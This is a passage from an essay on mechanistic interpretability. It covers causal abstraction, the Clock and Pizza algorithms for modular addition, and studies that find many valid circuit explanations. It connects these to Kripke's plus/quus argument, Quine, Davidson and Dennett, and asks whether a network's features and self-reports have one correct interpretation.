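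A second network keeps a, b and c in three separate states and adds them in a single step. If we map a + b to the first two states together, swapping those states gives 4 + 0 + 3 = 7, as left-first predicts. If we map b + c to the last two states together, swapping those gives 1 + 0 + 7 = 8, as right-first predicts. Both algorithms pass for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes either partial sum.

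Large networks seldom pass such tests perfectly. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that researchers who study these networks in effect aim for approximate causal abstraction, a looser standard.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The best case for looking inside comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 10 + 3 makes 1. Networks that learn tasks like this often memorise their training examples first and much later suddenly begin to get unseen ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that the network's internal complexity typically falls at that point. This suggests that the memorised list has been replaced by a compact rule, which researchers can hope to find.

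Neel Nanda and colleagues found one, now known as the Clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and found a second. Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/59 for some whole number k. (An ordinary clock has 12 in place of 59, and k is 1.)

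The Clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

The Pizza takes the average of the two points instead. Their midpoint is

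cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network can find the answer from the line. (The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name.) The score for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary network layers compute easily, rather than products of the inputs. For instance, it can get from half the total angle, t, to the whole angle by using |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t.

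On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The points for 6 and 7 are neighbours, so their midpoint is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the rim. The points for 10 and 3 are far apart, so their midpoint is on the same line but only 0.26 of the way out. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 both times, whereas the Pizza gives it 0.97 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second. The correct answer still scores highest, because the Pizza shrinks every candidate's score by the same factor. The method fails only when the numbers are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, and the networks also use several circles with different values of k, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another.

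Zhong and colleagues measured this difference in two ways. First, they divided the variation in correct-answer scores among pairs with the same a − b by the overall variation in those scores, and called the ratio distance irrelevance. A ratio near 0 means that a − b accounts for nearly all the variation, as expected for the Pizza. The second measurement uses gradients, which express how much a score changes when an internal value changes slightly. Because the Pizza adds the two points before doing anything else, a small change to either point has the same effect, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing one point depends on where the other one is.

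They compared a network with normal attention, which can multiply, with one whose attention they fixed at a constant value so that it could not multiply.

| | Fixed attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. They also varied attention strength between the two extremes and found a fairly sharp shift from Pizza to Clock at a point that depends on the network's width.

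This is good evidence that the two networks work differently, even though both get every sum right. An observer who had the scores as well as the answers could have found some of this evidence without looking inside, since distance irrelevance uses only those outputs.

The measurements, however, decide between two candidates that the researchers already had in mind. Some networks appear to run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had arranged the numbers in circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Others arranged them along lines or more elaborate curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. "Pizza" is the name of a family of mechanisms, because the researchers identify it by its pattern of scores and not by a particular circuit.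 The circuits they saw in trained networks were more complicated than the version with absolute values given above.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks so small that they could list all, or nearly all, of the candidate explanations. Their main example computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many formulas compute this, including "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 within the depth they allowed.

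The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it in two ways. First, they removed every possible combination of parts and kept the 85 remaining circuits that still computed the function perfectly. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to label the neurons as logical steps that fitted their activations, or 45,543 in all. In the second search, they started with an algorithm and used the swap test to look for groups of neurons that could stand for its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

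Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. A network may contain several circuits that can each give the right answers alone, and use them together. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, which seems too strict if the network has a spare copy. Redundancy does not reconcile the two different algorithms that both passed the swap test, however. They may be more like left-first and right-first in the second adding network. The test accepts both of those because it checks only the effects of swaps,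 so an algorithm can pass even when its intermediate step is missing from the network.

A function with two true-or-false inputs also provides very little evidence, because it has only four possible input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several such functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. This is some reason to hope that richer behaviour fits fewer explanations. But when they trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

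### Mappings of unlimited complexity

In these small networks, a mapping could assign a variable only to particular neurons. Researchers usually allow broader mappings, because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons. They translate a layer's states into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and translate back. The translation has to be reversible and is usually linear, meaning each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it.

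They proved that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task passes the swap test on any network that performs the task. (The swaps use only states and values that some input can produce.) The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
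- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem holds roughly because a complicated enough translation can recover the input from any layer that keeps all the information about it. For each swap, the translation can then supply a state that makes the rest of the network produce whatever the algorithm predicts. The outputs match the predictions only because the translation contains the algorithm. The theorem does not apply to the first adding network, which violates the second assumption. That network keeps the sum of a and b but loses the separate numbers, so even a translation of unlimited complexity could not make right-first pass.

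A proof that a translation exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained translations of increasing complexity. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and must judge whether the pairs both match or both differ. How well an algorithm that first checks each pair fitted the layers of a trained network depended on the translation's complexity. With linear translations, it fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to locate where the network checks the pairs. With complex translations, the difference between layers vanished. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the algorithm's predictions held for over 80 per cent of swaps.

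They then tested language models from the Pythia family, which comes in many sizes and with copies saved at different stages of training. The task was to continue text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse. With complex translations, the algorithm passed essentially every swap in untrained models of all sizes, even though these models have random weights and cannot do the task at all. Passing the test therefore does not show that training has produced the algorithm.

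Two results from Sutter and colleagues make this problem less serious. One proposed algorithm, which only copies the first item, never matched on more than about half of the swaps, probably because the translations were not powerful enough. And when they tested a translation on names that were not in its training data, it mostly failed. The successful translations had apparently encoded facts about particular names instead of finding a variable that the model uses for names in general.

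### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

Researchers generated the explanations in these results for the test. In another case, two teams studied the same kind of network in good faith and reached different conclusions.

The networks learned to combine shuffles of a small pack of cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle, which the network has to output. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles a group and the operation of combining two of them group multiplication.

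Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks use matrices. A representation assigns each shuffle a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their shuffles. For one network trained on five cards, the representations they identified accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variance in the input weights but only 59 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

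Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for five and six cards but found a different pattern, in which almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each shared by a whole class of shuffles called a coset. All the shuffles that bring the fifth card to the top form one such class.

In their example, a neuron helps to determine whether the combined shuffle puts the fifth card on top. One of its inputs depends on where the first shuffle puts the fifth card, and is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for places one to five. The other depends on which place the second shuffle takes the new top card from, and is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If the places match, the fifth card ends up on top and the inputs cancel. Suppose the first shuffle puts the fifth card in second place (−2). If the second shuffle then moves the second card to the top (2), the sum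 is 0 and the neuron stays inactive. If it leaves the top card where it is (4), the sum is 2 and the neuron becomes active, so the fifth card cannot be on top. The network treats negative sums as 0, so it needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. There are 25 such questions, one for each combination of card and place, and their answers identify the combined shuffle.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and found structure that both teams had overlooked. In the weights of networks trained on four cards, they found tetrahedra. A tetrahedron has four corners, and every shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way. A matrix describes how this movement acts on the whole of space, but the movement also just shuffles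 the corners. For five cards, they found the equivalent in four-dimensional space, which is five evenly spaced points. On their account, the first team had noticed the matrices and the second had noticed the classes, and both belong to one structure.

They also devised a stricter check than the earlier teams had used, which turns an explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Trying every pair of shuffles always gives such a guarantee, but a good explanation should give one faster by identifying regularities the program can use. The minimum has to hold whether or not the explanation is true, so a bad explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on five cards, and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. They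 could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

Wu and colleagues wrote the programs for their competitors' explanations as well as their own, so the comparison is not quite neutral. Their explanation also fell short of the 95 per cent guarantee for more than half of the networks. Still, if they are right, the two explanations that looked incompatible are partial descriptions of the same procedure, unlike the Clock and the Pizza, which are two different procedures. Finding two explanations therefore does not by itself show that there are two mechanisms.

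### One mechanism or many

Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether looking inside a language model identifies a single mechanism. Both start from the fact that automated methods for finding circuits give different results on different runs.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task in which the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, some further text, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They built the sequences from tokens ranging from rare to common and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone do not show that the models copy rare tokens by a special mechanism.

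But each circuit worked about as well when the researchers tested it on the other frequencies. The connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. Swapping internal states between rare and common cases also left the copying intact. Repeated searches at the same frequency gave different circuits too, which suggests that the search selects somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

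A negative result like this is weak evidence if the method could not have found a difference. To check that it could, Makou and colleagues trained six small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that the two rules relied on different components by disabling parts of the networks, and their method detected the difference. They do not claim to have ruled out finer differences, such as those between features inside a single component.

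Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion. He asked whether two competent auditors using the same tool on the same model would describe it in the same way. He used GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, and the task about Juana and Kristi. He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a part and how to measure success, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. About 48 per cent of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and about 44 per cent mainly in the late ones.

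Mahale concluded that these were not interchangeable forms of one mechanism, unlike those Makou and colleagues had found. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, hardly more than their overall success rates would produce by chance. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

This figure is weaker evidence of rival mechanisms than it looks. A third of his circuits had only 10 of the model's more than 32,000 connections. The smallest circuits were right about 51 per cent of the time, which is roughly chance for a choice between two names. Disagreement between circuits that barely perform the task shows that they are poor explanations, not that they are good explanations of different things. The largest circuits were right about 95 per cent of the time and agreed on about 92 per cent of examples. Their few mistakes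 fell on different examples, but those mistakes come from what the search left out and reveal little about the part that works.

Another difference is that Makou and colleagues kept the search method and changed the words, while Mahale kept the task and changed the method. It is quite possible that a method finds interchangeable circuits when its settings stay the same and non-interchangeable ones when they change. Makou and colleagues have the better evidence about mechanisms, since they tested directly for shared function and checked that the test could detect a difference. Mahale's evidence is better on what happens when analysts choose their own settings, but so far it covers only one model and one task.

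### Ways to narrow the field

Researchers can record all of a system's weights and activations, but they have no agreed standard for when a short description of them is the right one.

Preferring simpler explanations rules out some of them but does not leave only one. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear translations became more successful during training as the model's own performance improved, whereas complex translations did equally well from the start. This suggests that limiting complexity removes the most absurd results. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify the linear limit in general, and other researchers have found information that networks store in non-linear ways. Linear translations also sometimes did better than the model itself, so they too may contribute something that the model lacks. Méloux and colleagues found their thousands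 of mappings without any translation, and they ask why one should dismiss a quite different explanation because it involves one more neuron. In the second adding network, left-first and right-first are equally simple.

A more demanding standard is whether an explanation predicts the results of new interventions. This test exposed the translations that worked only for familiar names, and it also provided the best support for Haiku's addition table. Researchers who fit an explanation to one set of swaps should have to test it on another. The test cannot separate left-first from right-first, because both predict the result of every swap that they describe. It does favour a third account, in which the network keeps the three numbers separate and adds them all at once, because this account also predicts the result of swapping b alone. But if researchers always preferred the explanation that predicts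 the most interventions, they would end up back at the complete list of weights, which explains very little even though it predicts every result.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, because each level has its own mechanisms, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. This is a sensible response to some of the cases. The Pizza is a pattern in the scores, and particular circuits below it produce that pattern, so an account of one need not compete with an account of the other. But this response does not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised, because they held the purpose and the level of description fixed and still found different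 formulas for the same function in the same network. Calling the Clock and the Pizza two perspectives would not help either, since they predict different scores for 10 + 3.

The remaining option is to accept that several explanations are equally good and rely only on what they have in common. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two mathematical formulations that posit different things but make the same predictions. Makou and colleagues suggest a practical method, which is to repeat the search for a circuit and keep the connections that appear in most runs. This works if the acceptable explanations agree on the question being asked. They did for copying, where the shared core produced nearly all of the behaviour. In Mahale's study they disagreed even on whether the behaviour belonged to the early or late layers, although a stricter requirement for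 task performance would have excluded many of the circuits.

Agreement of this limited kind may be enough for checking self-reports. Haiku's statement that it carried the one is false if no acceptable account of its addition includes a carry, even if several acceptable accounts remain. The statement is not automatically true if one of them includes a carry, since another may not. Which accounts are acceptable depends on the mappings that researchers allow. If they allow any mapping, then under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues, column addition would pass the swap test on any network that adds correctly, and the test could never count against a network's claim to have carried the one. Researchers therefore have to limit the mappings before they look, because otherwise they can make the self-report come out true by choosing a sufficiently complicated mapping.

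## Whether a mechanism has one correct interpretation

Researchers who knew every causal step in a network could still disagree about what its internal states represent and which rule it follows. Several philosophers have argued that some of these disagreements have no right answer.

Suppose researchers find a feature in a language model that becomes active on almost every text about rabbits they try, and on few others. They label it "rabbit", but "long-eared animal" fits the same results. If the model later reports that it had rabbits in mind when it chose a word, the researchers might check the report by looking for this feature, but the reliability of that check depends on how accurate their label is.

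### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, but acknowledged that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version.

Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, called quus:

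x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the dispute is about whether Jones means addition by "plus". The sceptic lets her assume that her memory is perfect and that she can survey everything she has ever done or thought. If she still cannot find anything that made "plus" mean addition, the sceptic concludes that nothing did. This is a claim of indeterminacy, whereas doubts about her memory would support only a claim of underdetermination.

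Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the argument to two premises and a conclusion. Applied to Jones, they are:

1. No facts about Jones determine that her "+" means addition rather than quaddition.
2. If no facts about Jones determine this, it is not true that she means addition rather than quaddition.
3. Therefore, it is not true that she means addition rather than quaddition.

The second premise assumes that meaning something must consist in some fact about the person who means it. Kripke defended the first premise by considering each candidate fact in turn. Jones's past use doesn't determine which function he means, because every sum he has done has the same answer under both.

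Jones might object that she learned a method rather than a list of answers. For example, she could count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But the sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant to count unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, and then to say 5. The sceptic can also reinterpret column addition, even though a practised adder has used every entry in its table of 100 pairs of digits. Besides the table and a rule for carrying, the method includes an instruction to go on to the next column until none is left. Jones has followed that instruction for only a limited number of columns, so perhaps it meant "go on for twelve columns, then write 5". If she gives herself a further instruction about how to understand "go on", the sceptic can reinterpret that too.

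The argument applies to any word, and to the present as well as the past. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Most of the later literature is an attempt to find where the argument goes wrong.

### What Jones would have said

A natural reply is that Jones meant addition because she was disposed to give the sum. Two popular theories of mental content develop this idea. According to causal theories, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. According to conceptual role theories, what a state represents depends on how it leads to other states. Both are attractive for neural networks because researchers can measure causes and effects in them.

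Kripke's first objection was that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that Jones would die before taking them in, so she is not disposed to give their sum. If the sceptic redefines quus to differ from addition only among those numbers, her dispositions fit both functions. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass would survive the trip, so Jones might have dispositions that extend to sums she could never reach. Paul Boghossian answered that a glass on Alpha Centauri could still be the same sort of glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen with such a brain, but nobody would conclude that she has the potential to win the world chess title.

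People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose Smith regularly forgets to carry, and gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. If she means whatever function her answers follow, she has made no mistake, because she has correctly computed a function that is like addition but without carrying.

In 2020 Jared Warren proposed to explain what a person means by "plus" by counting only the answers she gives in normal conditions, when she is clear-headed. For her to mean addition, the proportion of answers other than the sum must shrink towards zero as she does more problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who meant quus, but kept giving the sum by mistake, would also meet this condition. To exclude her, the definition of "normal" would have to mention what she means, which is what Warren set out to explain.

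Kripke's third objection was that a disposition concerns what Jones will say, while meaning concerns what she ought to say. Philosophers still dispute whether meaning involves an "ought" in any strong sense. The other two objections assume only that some answers are correct and others are not.

### What counts as a malfunction

In a 1984 lecture, Kripke discussed the idea that the workings inside Jones, or inside a calculator, might give a firmer basis for interpretation than a list of likely answers. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. One adding machine carries a one by turning a gear, and another by sending an electric pulse. The gear's turn or the pulse counts as a carry only because of the program the machine is running, so something must determine that it is running that program rather than another.

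Burgess uses the example of multiplication. No machine with a fixed amount of memory can multiply numbers of any length, though one can add them if it reads them column by column, because it has to remember only whether to carry. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product of numbers below some enormous limit and 0 otherwise. The limit can be higher than any number that anyone will ever enter into a calculator.

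A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program one takes it to be running. So to say that a calculator multiplies because it would give the product of any two numbers if it never malfunctioned is to assume that it is supposed to multiply. If a device returned 0 for two gigantic numbers, it would be faulty as a multiplier, but it would be working correctly if its function were to multiply smaller numbers and return 0 for ones that large. A physicist could describe every movement inside the device without learning which function it was supposed to compute.

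People decide which interpretation of an ordinary calculator is correct by appealing to what its designers intended. Kripke contrasted such calculators with an object that fell from the sky, and Burgess adds that the brain had no human designer whose intentions anyone could consult.

A trained network falls in between. Its developers want correct sums from it, so they can call a wrong sum a malfunction. But the rabbit feature emerged in training, and the developers had no intentions about it. If it becomes active on a text about hares, someone who knows every weight can explain how that happened but can't say whether it was a mistake.

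### Gavagai

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine had raised a related problem about translating words. He imagined a linguist studying a language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might apply to undetached parts of rabbits, which are present whenever a rabbit is. She could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she would have to identify the local expression for "is the same as". If she translates that expression as "is part of the same rabbit as", the answers fit "rabbit part" just as well.

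The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* describes a general way to construct such alternatives. The linguist replaces each physical object with everything in space and time except that object, then reinterprets each predicate so that it is true of the replacement exactly when it was true of the original. "Rover is a dog" is now about the whole universe apart from Rover, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. Asking the speaker which she means does not help, because the linguist can reinterpret her answer in the same way.

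Quine thought this much was trivial to prove, but it concerns only what the parts of a sentence refer to. He also suggested that two translations might both be correct even if they differ in what whole sentences convey. He later called this a conjecture, and there are no examples of it, except perhaps very artificial ones. In his view, rival translations could both fit a complete physical description of the speaker, so looking inside her head would not decide between them.

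*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) applies Quine's argument to neural networks. One of its examples is an image classifier that came to associate the label "wolf" with snow because every wolf in its training photographs was standing in snow. Demichelis argues that such a system faces the same problem as Quine's linguist. But researchers can test whether the classifier responds to wolves or to snow by showing it a wolf on grass and an empty snowfield, whereas no photograph shows a rabbit without its parts. Demichelis also concludes that searching for the rules by which networks apply words is futile. The wolf example does not support that general conclusion, because researchers could identify the classifier's mistaken rule.

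### Davidson's interpreter

Donald Davidson, a philosopher much influenced by Quine, asked how an interpreter could begin without knowing what a speaker believes or what her words mean. Knowing either would reveal the other. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he proposed starting with which sentences speakers hold true and in what circumstances, because an interpreter can often tell this without understanding the sentences. If Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is not, this is evidence that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining.

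The inference works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. Davidson therefore adopted a principle of charity, under which an interpreter should read speakers as largely consistent and correct by the interpreter's own standards. He thought that if an interpretation made most of someone's beliefs absurd, there would be no reason to regard them as beliefs about anything in particular.

Charity still allows a speaker to be mistaken. Davidson described a companion who sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome yawl. (Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands.) He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The interpreter has to decide between an odd belief and an odd use of a word by considering what else the man says and does. Davidson accepted that several complete interpretations might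 do equally well, and compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

The principle of charity rules out too few interpretations of a single feature. The most charitable label would list every text that activates the feature, since the feature would then never be wrong. Davidson could exclude such interpretations of Kurt because they would make nonsense of the rest of his life. An interpreter has much less evidence about a feature, namely what activates it and how it affects the rest of the network.

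### What more tests could settle

A better choice of texts would resolve most disagreements about how to label features. These arguments are therefore a weak reason to give up on labelling altogether, though they are sometimes presented as one.

| Rival to the label "rabbit" | Where the two labels differ | Could tests decide between them? |
|---|---|---|
| The word "rabbit" | Texts that say "bunny", or texts in French | Yes |
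| Long-eared animal | Texts about hares or donkeys | Yes |
| Rabbit in texts short enough for the model to process, teapot in longer ones | Only in texts that the model cannot process | No |
| Undetached rabbit parts | In no text | No |
| Whatever activates the feature, including the odd hare | In whether the hares count as mistakes | No, because tests show when the feature is active but not when it should be |

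Researchers can settle more questions by intervening on the model. For example, they could strengthen the feature and see whether the model starts to write about rabbits or about long ears. They tested the label on Haiku's addition table in a similar way by changing the entry, and the year in a citation changed as predicted. But even a complete record of causes and effects would not settle the last three rows of the table.

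The hare example matters in practice because real features rarely fit a simple label exactly. Researchers who find a feature active on 95 rabbit texts and 5 hare texts have to choose between a simple label with a few errors and a more complicated label with none. The teapot and rabbit-part examples are unlikely to cause problems in laboratory work.

Recent work on language models has tended not to separate the testable and untestable questions. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, compare a model's training data to Jones's past sums. They report that models trained on addition get nearly every sum right for numbers up to the length they trained on, but that accuracy collapses on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier work extended the range, but none removed the collapse. They think the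 plus/quus problem predicts this.

The models' failure on unfamiliar lengths is good evidence that they had not learned a procedure that works at any length. But Kripke's problem does not predict how well anyone will add. A model that got every sum right up to a million digits would still fit a version of quus that diverges from addition on longer sums. And a model that fails at ten digits might be following the rule for addition badly, as Smith does when she forgets to carry. Barman and colleagues have shown a case of underdetermination, which longer tests reduce, because success on familiar lengths is poor evidence of success on unfamiliar ones.

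### What training selected the feature for

The most obvious way to decide what counts as an error for a feature is to look at its history. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that a thing's proper function is, roughly, the effect for which its predecessors were selected. On this view, a heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts were selected for pumping blood, not for the noise they also made.

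Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a soft-drink machine designed to accept American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where certain quarter-balboa coins have the same weight and size. The unchanged mechanism goes into the same physical state for both coins. But if the new owner chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then accepting one is now correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake. This difference lies entirely outside the machine, so even a perfect description of its workings would not include it.

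Training can have the same role as the Panamanian owner. Suppose the rabbit feature survived because it improved the model's predictions on texts about rabbits, while its activity on texts about hares made predictions slightly worse. That activity on hare texts is then an error, whatever any observer thinks. This is an advance on Kripke's sceptic, because it gives "malfunction" a meaning without appealing to anyone's intentions about the feature.

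However, a feature's training history cannot distinguish between interpretations that made no difference to training. If every text about a long-eared animal in the training data was about a rabbit, training would have rewarded the feature equally as a detector of rabbits or of long-eared animals. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about frogs, which snap at flies but also at other small dark things that move. Training history also cannot show whether the feature represents rabbits or rabbit parts, since no text could have rewarded one interpretation and penalised the other. Because training rewarded better prediction, the feature might also represent nothing about animals and only indicate that words such as "burrow" are likely to follow.

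Burgess has the more basic objection that Darwin removed purpose from biology, so we can say what a heart does but not what it is for. Defenders of proper functions can answer that by "function" they mean only the effect that explains why hearts spread. But they must still show why a feature *ought* to do what its predecessors happened to be rewarded for.

### Natural properties

David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for what people mean. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" applies to things that are green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Past use of the word "green" fits both green and grue, but green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, so Lewis held that "green" means green. He said the same of addition, writing that "quadding is worse by a disjunction"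 because its definition has an extra "or" in it.

Burgess compares this to a jeweller tapping a crystal. The taps are too few and too weak to mark out a whole plane, but the crystal splits along one because the plane was already there. He admits that his only response is disbelief.

For the rabbit feature, naturalness rules out the teapot interpretation and perhaps the one about rabbit parts. It helps less with hares, because Lewis's rule was to prefer the most natural property among those that fit the evidence, and someone has to decide how many hares can be misclassified before "rabbit" no longer fits. Many of the features that networks learn also follow human conventions. "Ends in 6" depends on writing numbers in base ten, and it is hard to see what natural division it could match. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions.

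The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a difficulty about self-knowledge. Jones usually knows what she means by "plus" without inferring it from anything, and other people take her word for it. If the structure of the world fixes what she means, it is unclear why she should have special authority about it.

### Real patterns

Dennett and most of his opponents agreed that the soft-drink machine's states meant only what its users took them to mean. These opponents insisted that human thoughts have a meaning of their own, but Dennett held that people are more sophisticated machines of the same general kind, and that no deeper fact settles what their states mean either.

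Dennett nevertheless thought that some interpretations are better than others. One can predict a chess program's moves from its electronics or its design, but it is often quicker to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, then work out its best move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he argued that when such a description predicts a system's behaviour more efficiently than a complete list of the details, it captures a real pattern, which exists whether or not anyone has noticed it.

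Dennett's account is about whole systems with beliefs and desires, but it extends fairly easily to a feature. The label "rabbit" summarises thousands of activations in one word and can be used to predict new ones. Adding teapots makes the description longer without improving its predictions. In the case of the hares, there are two real patterns, a simple one with some noise and a more complicated one with less. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could balance simplicity and accuracy differently, and that there might be no further fact to show that one of them was wrong.

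This seems the most satisfactory of the replies for an interpretability researcher, because it bases the choice of label on prediction, which the researcher can check. Accepting it also means partly conceding to Kripke, because whether the feature is a rabbit detector that fires on hares by mistake then depends on how much error one is willing to tolerate.

### Agreement with a community

The sceptical solution, which Kripke proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf, starts from the sceptic's conclusion that no fact about Jones alone makes her mean addition by "plus". On this view, other people are entitled to say that she means addition even without such a fact, if her answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on simple sums, and her mistakes are not bizarre. This practice is useful because, for example, someone buying five apples needs a grocer who counts as they do.

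A familiar criticism, which Boghossian developed, is that the solution relies on facts about which rule someone follows, after giving up such facts. It gives a rule for when people may say that Jones means addition. If no facts determine which rule Jones follows, the sceptic can ask what determines which rule the community follows.

The solution also suits words better than features. People correct one another's use of "rabbit", and a chatbot's users and developers can correct the chatbot's use of the word too. Nobody corrects the feature directly, and there is no community of features against which to judge it. Researchers' practice of labelling features governs only their own use of the labels. Barman and colleagues similarly note that speakers are subject to continuing correction, whereas a model under test is compared only with a fixed set of recorded judgements. They also point out that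 a practice can determine which answers are correct without revealing what produces them.

### If some of the indeterminacy is real

Burgess remarked in 2016 that one cannot ask a machine whether it is multiplying or nultiplying. That was reasonable for calculators, but a language model can now be asked. It will presumably say that it multiplies, but this does not help. Burgess notes that he too would say "multiplying", and the sceptic is asking what he means by that word. A self-report cannot show which of two interpretations is correct if the report itself can be interpreted in both ways.

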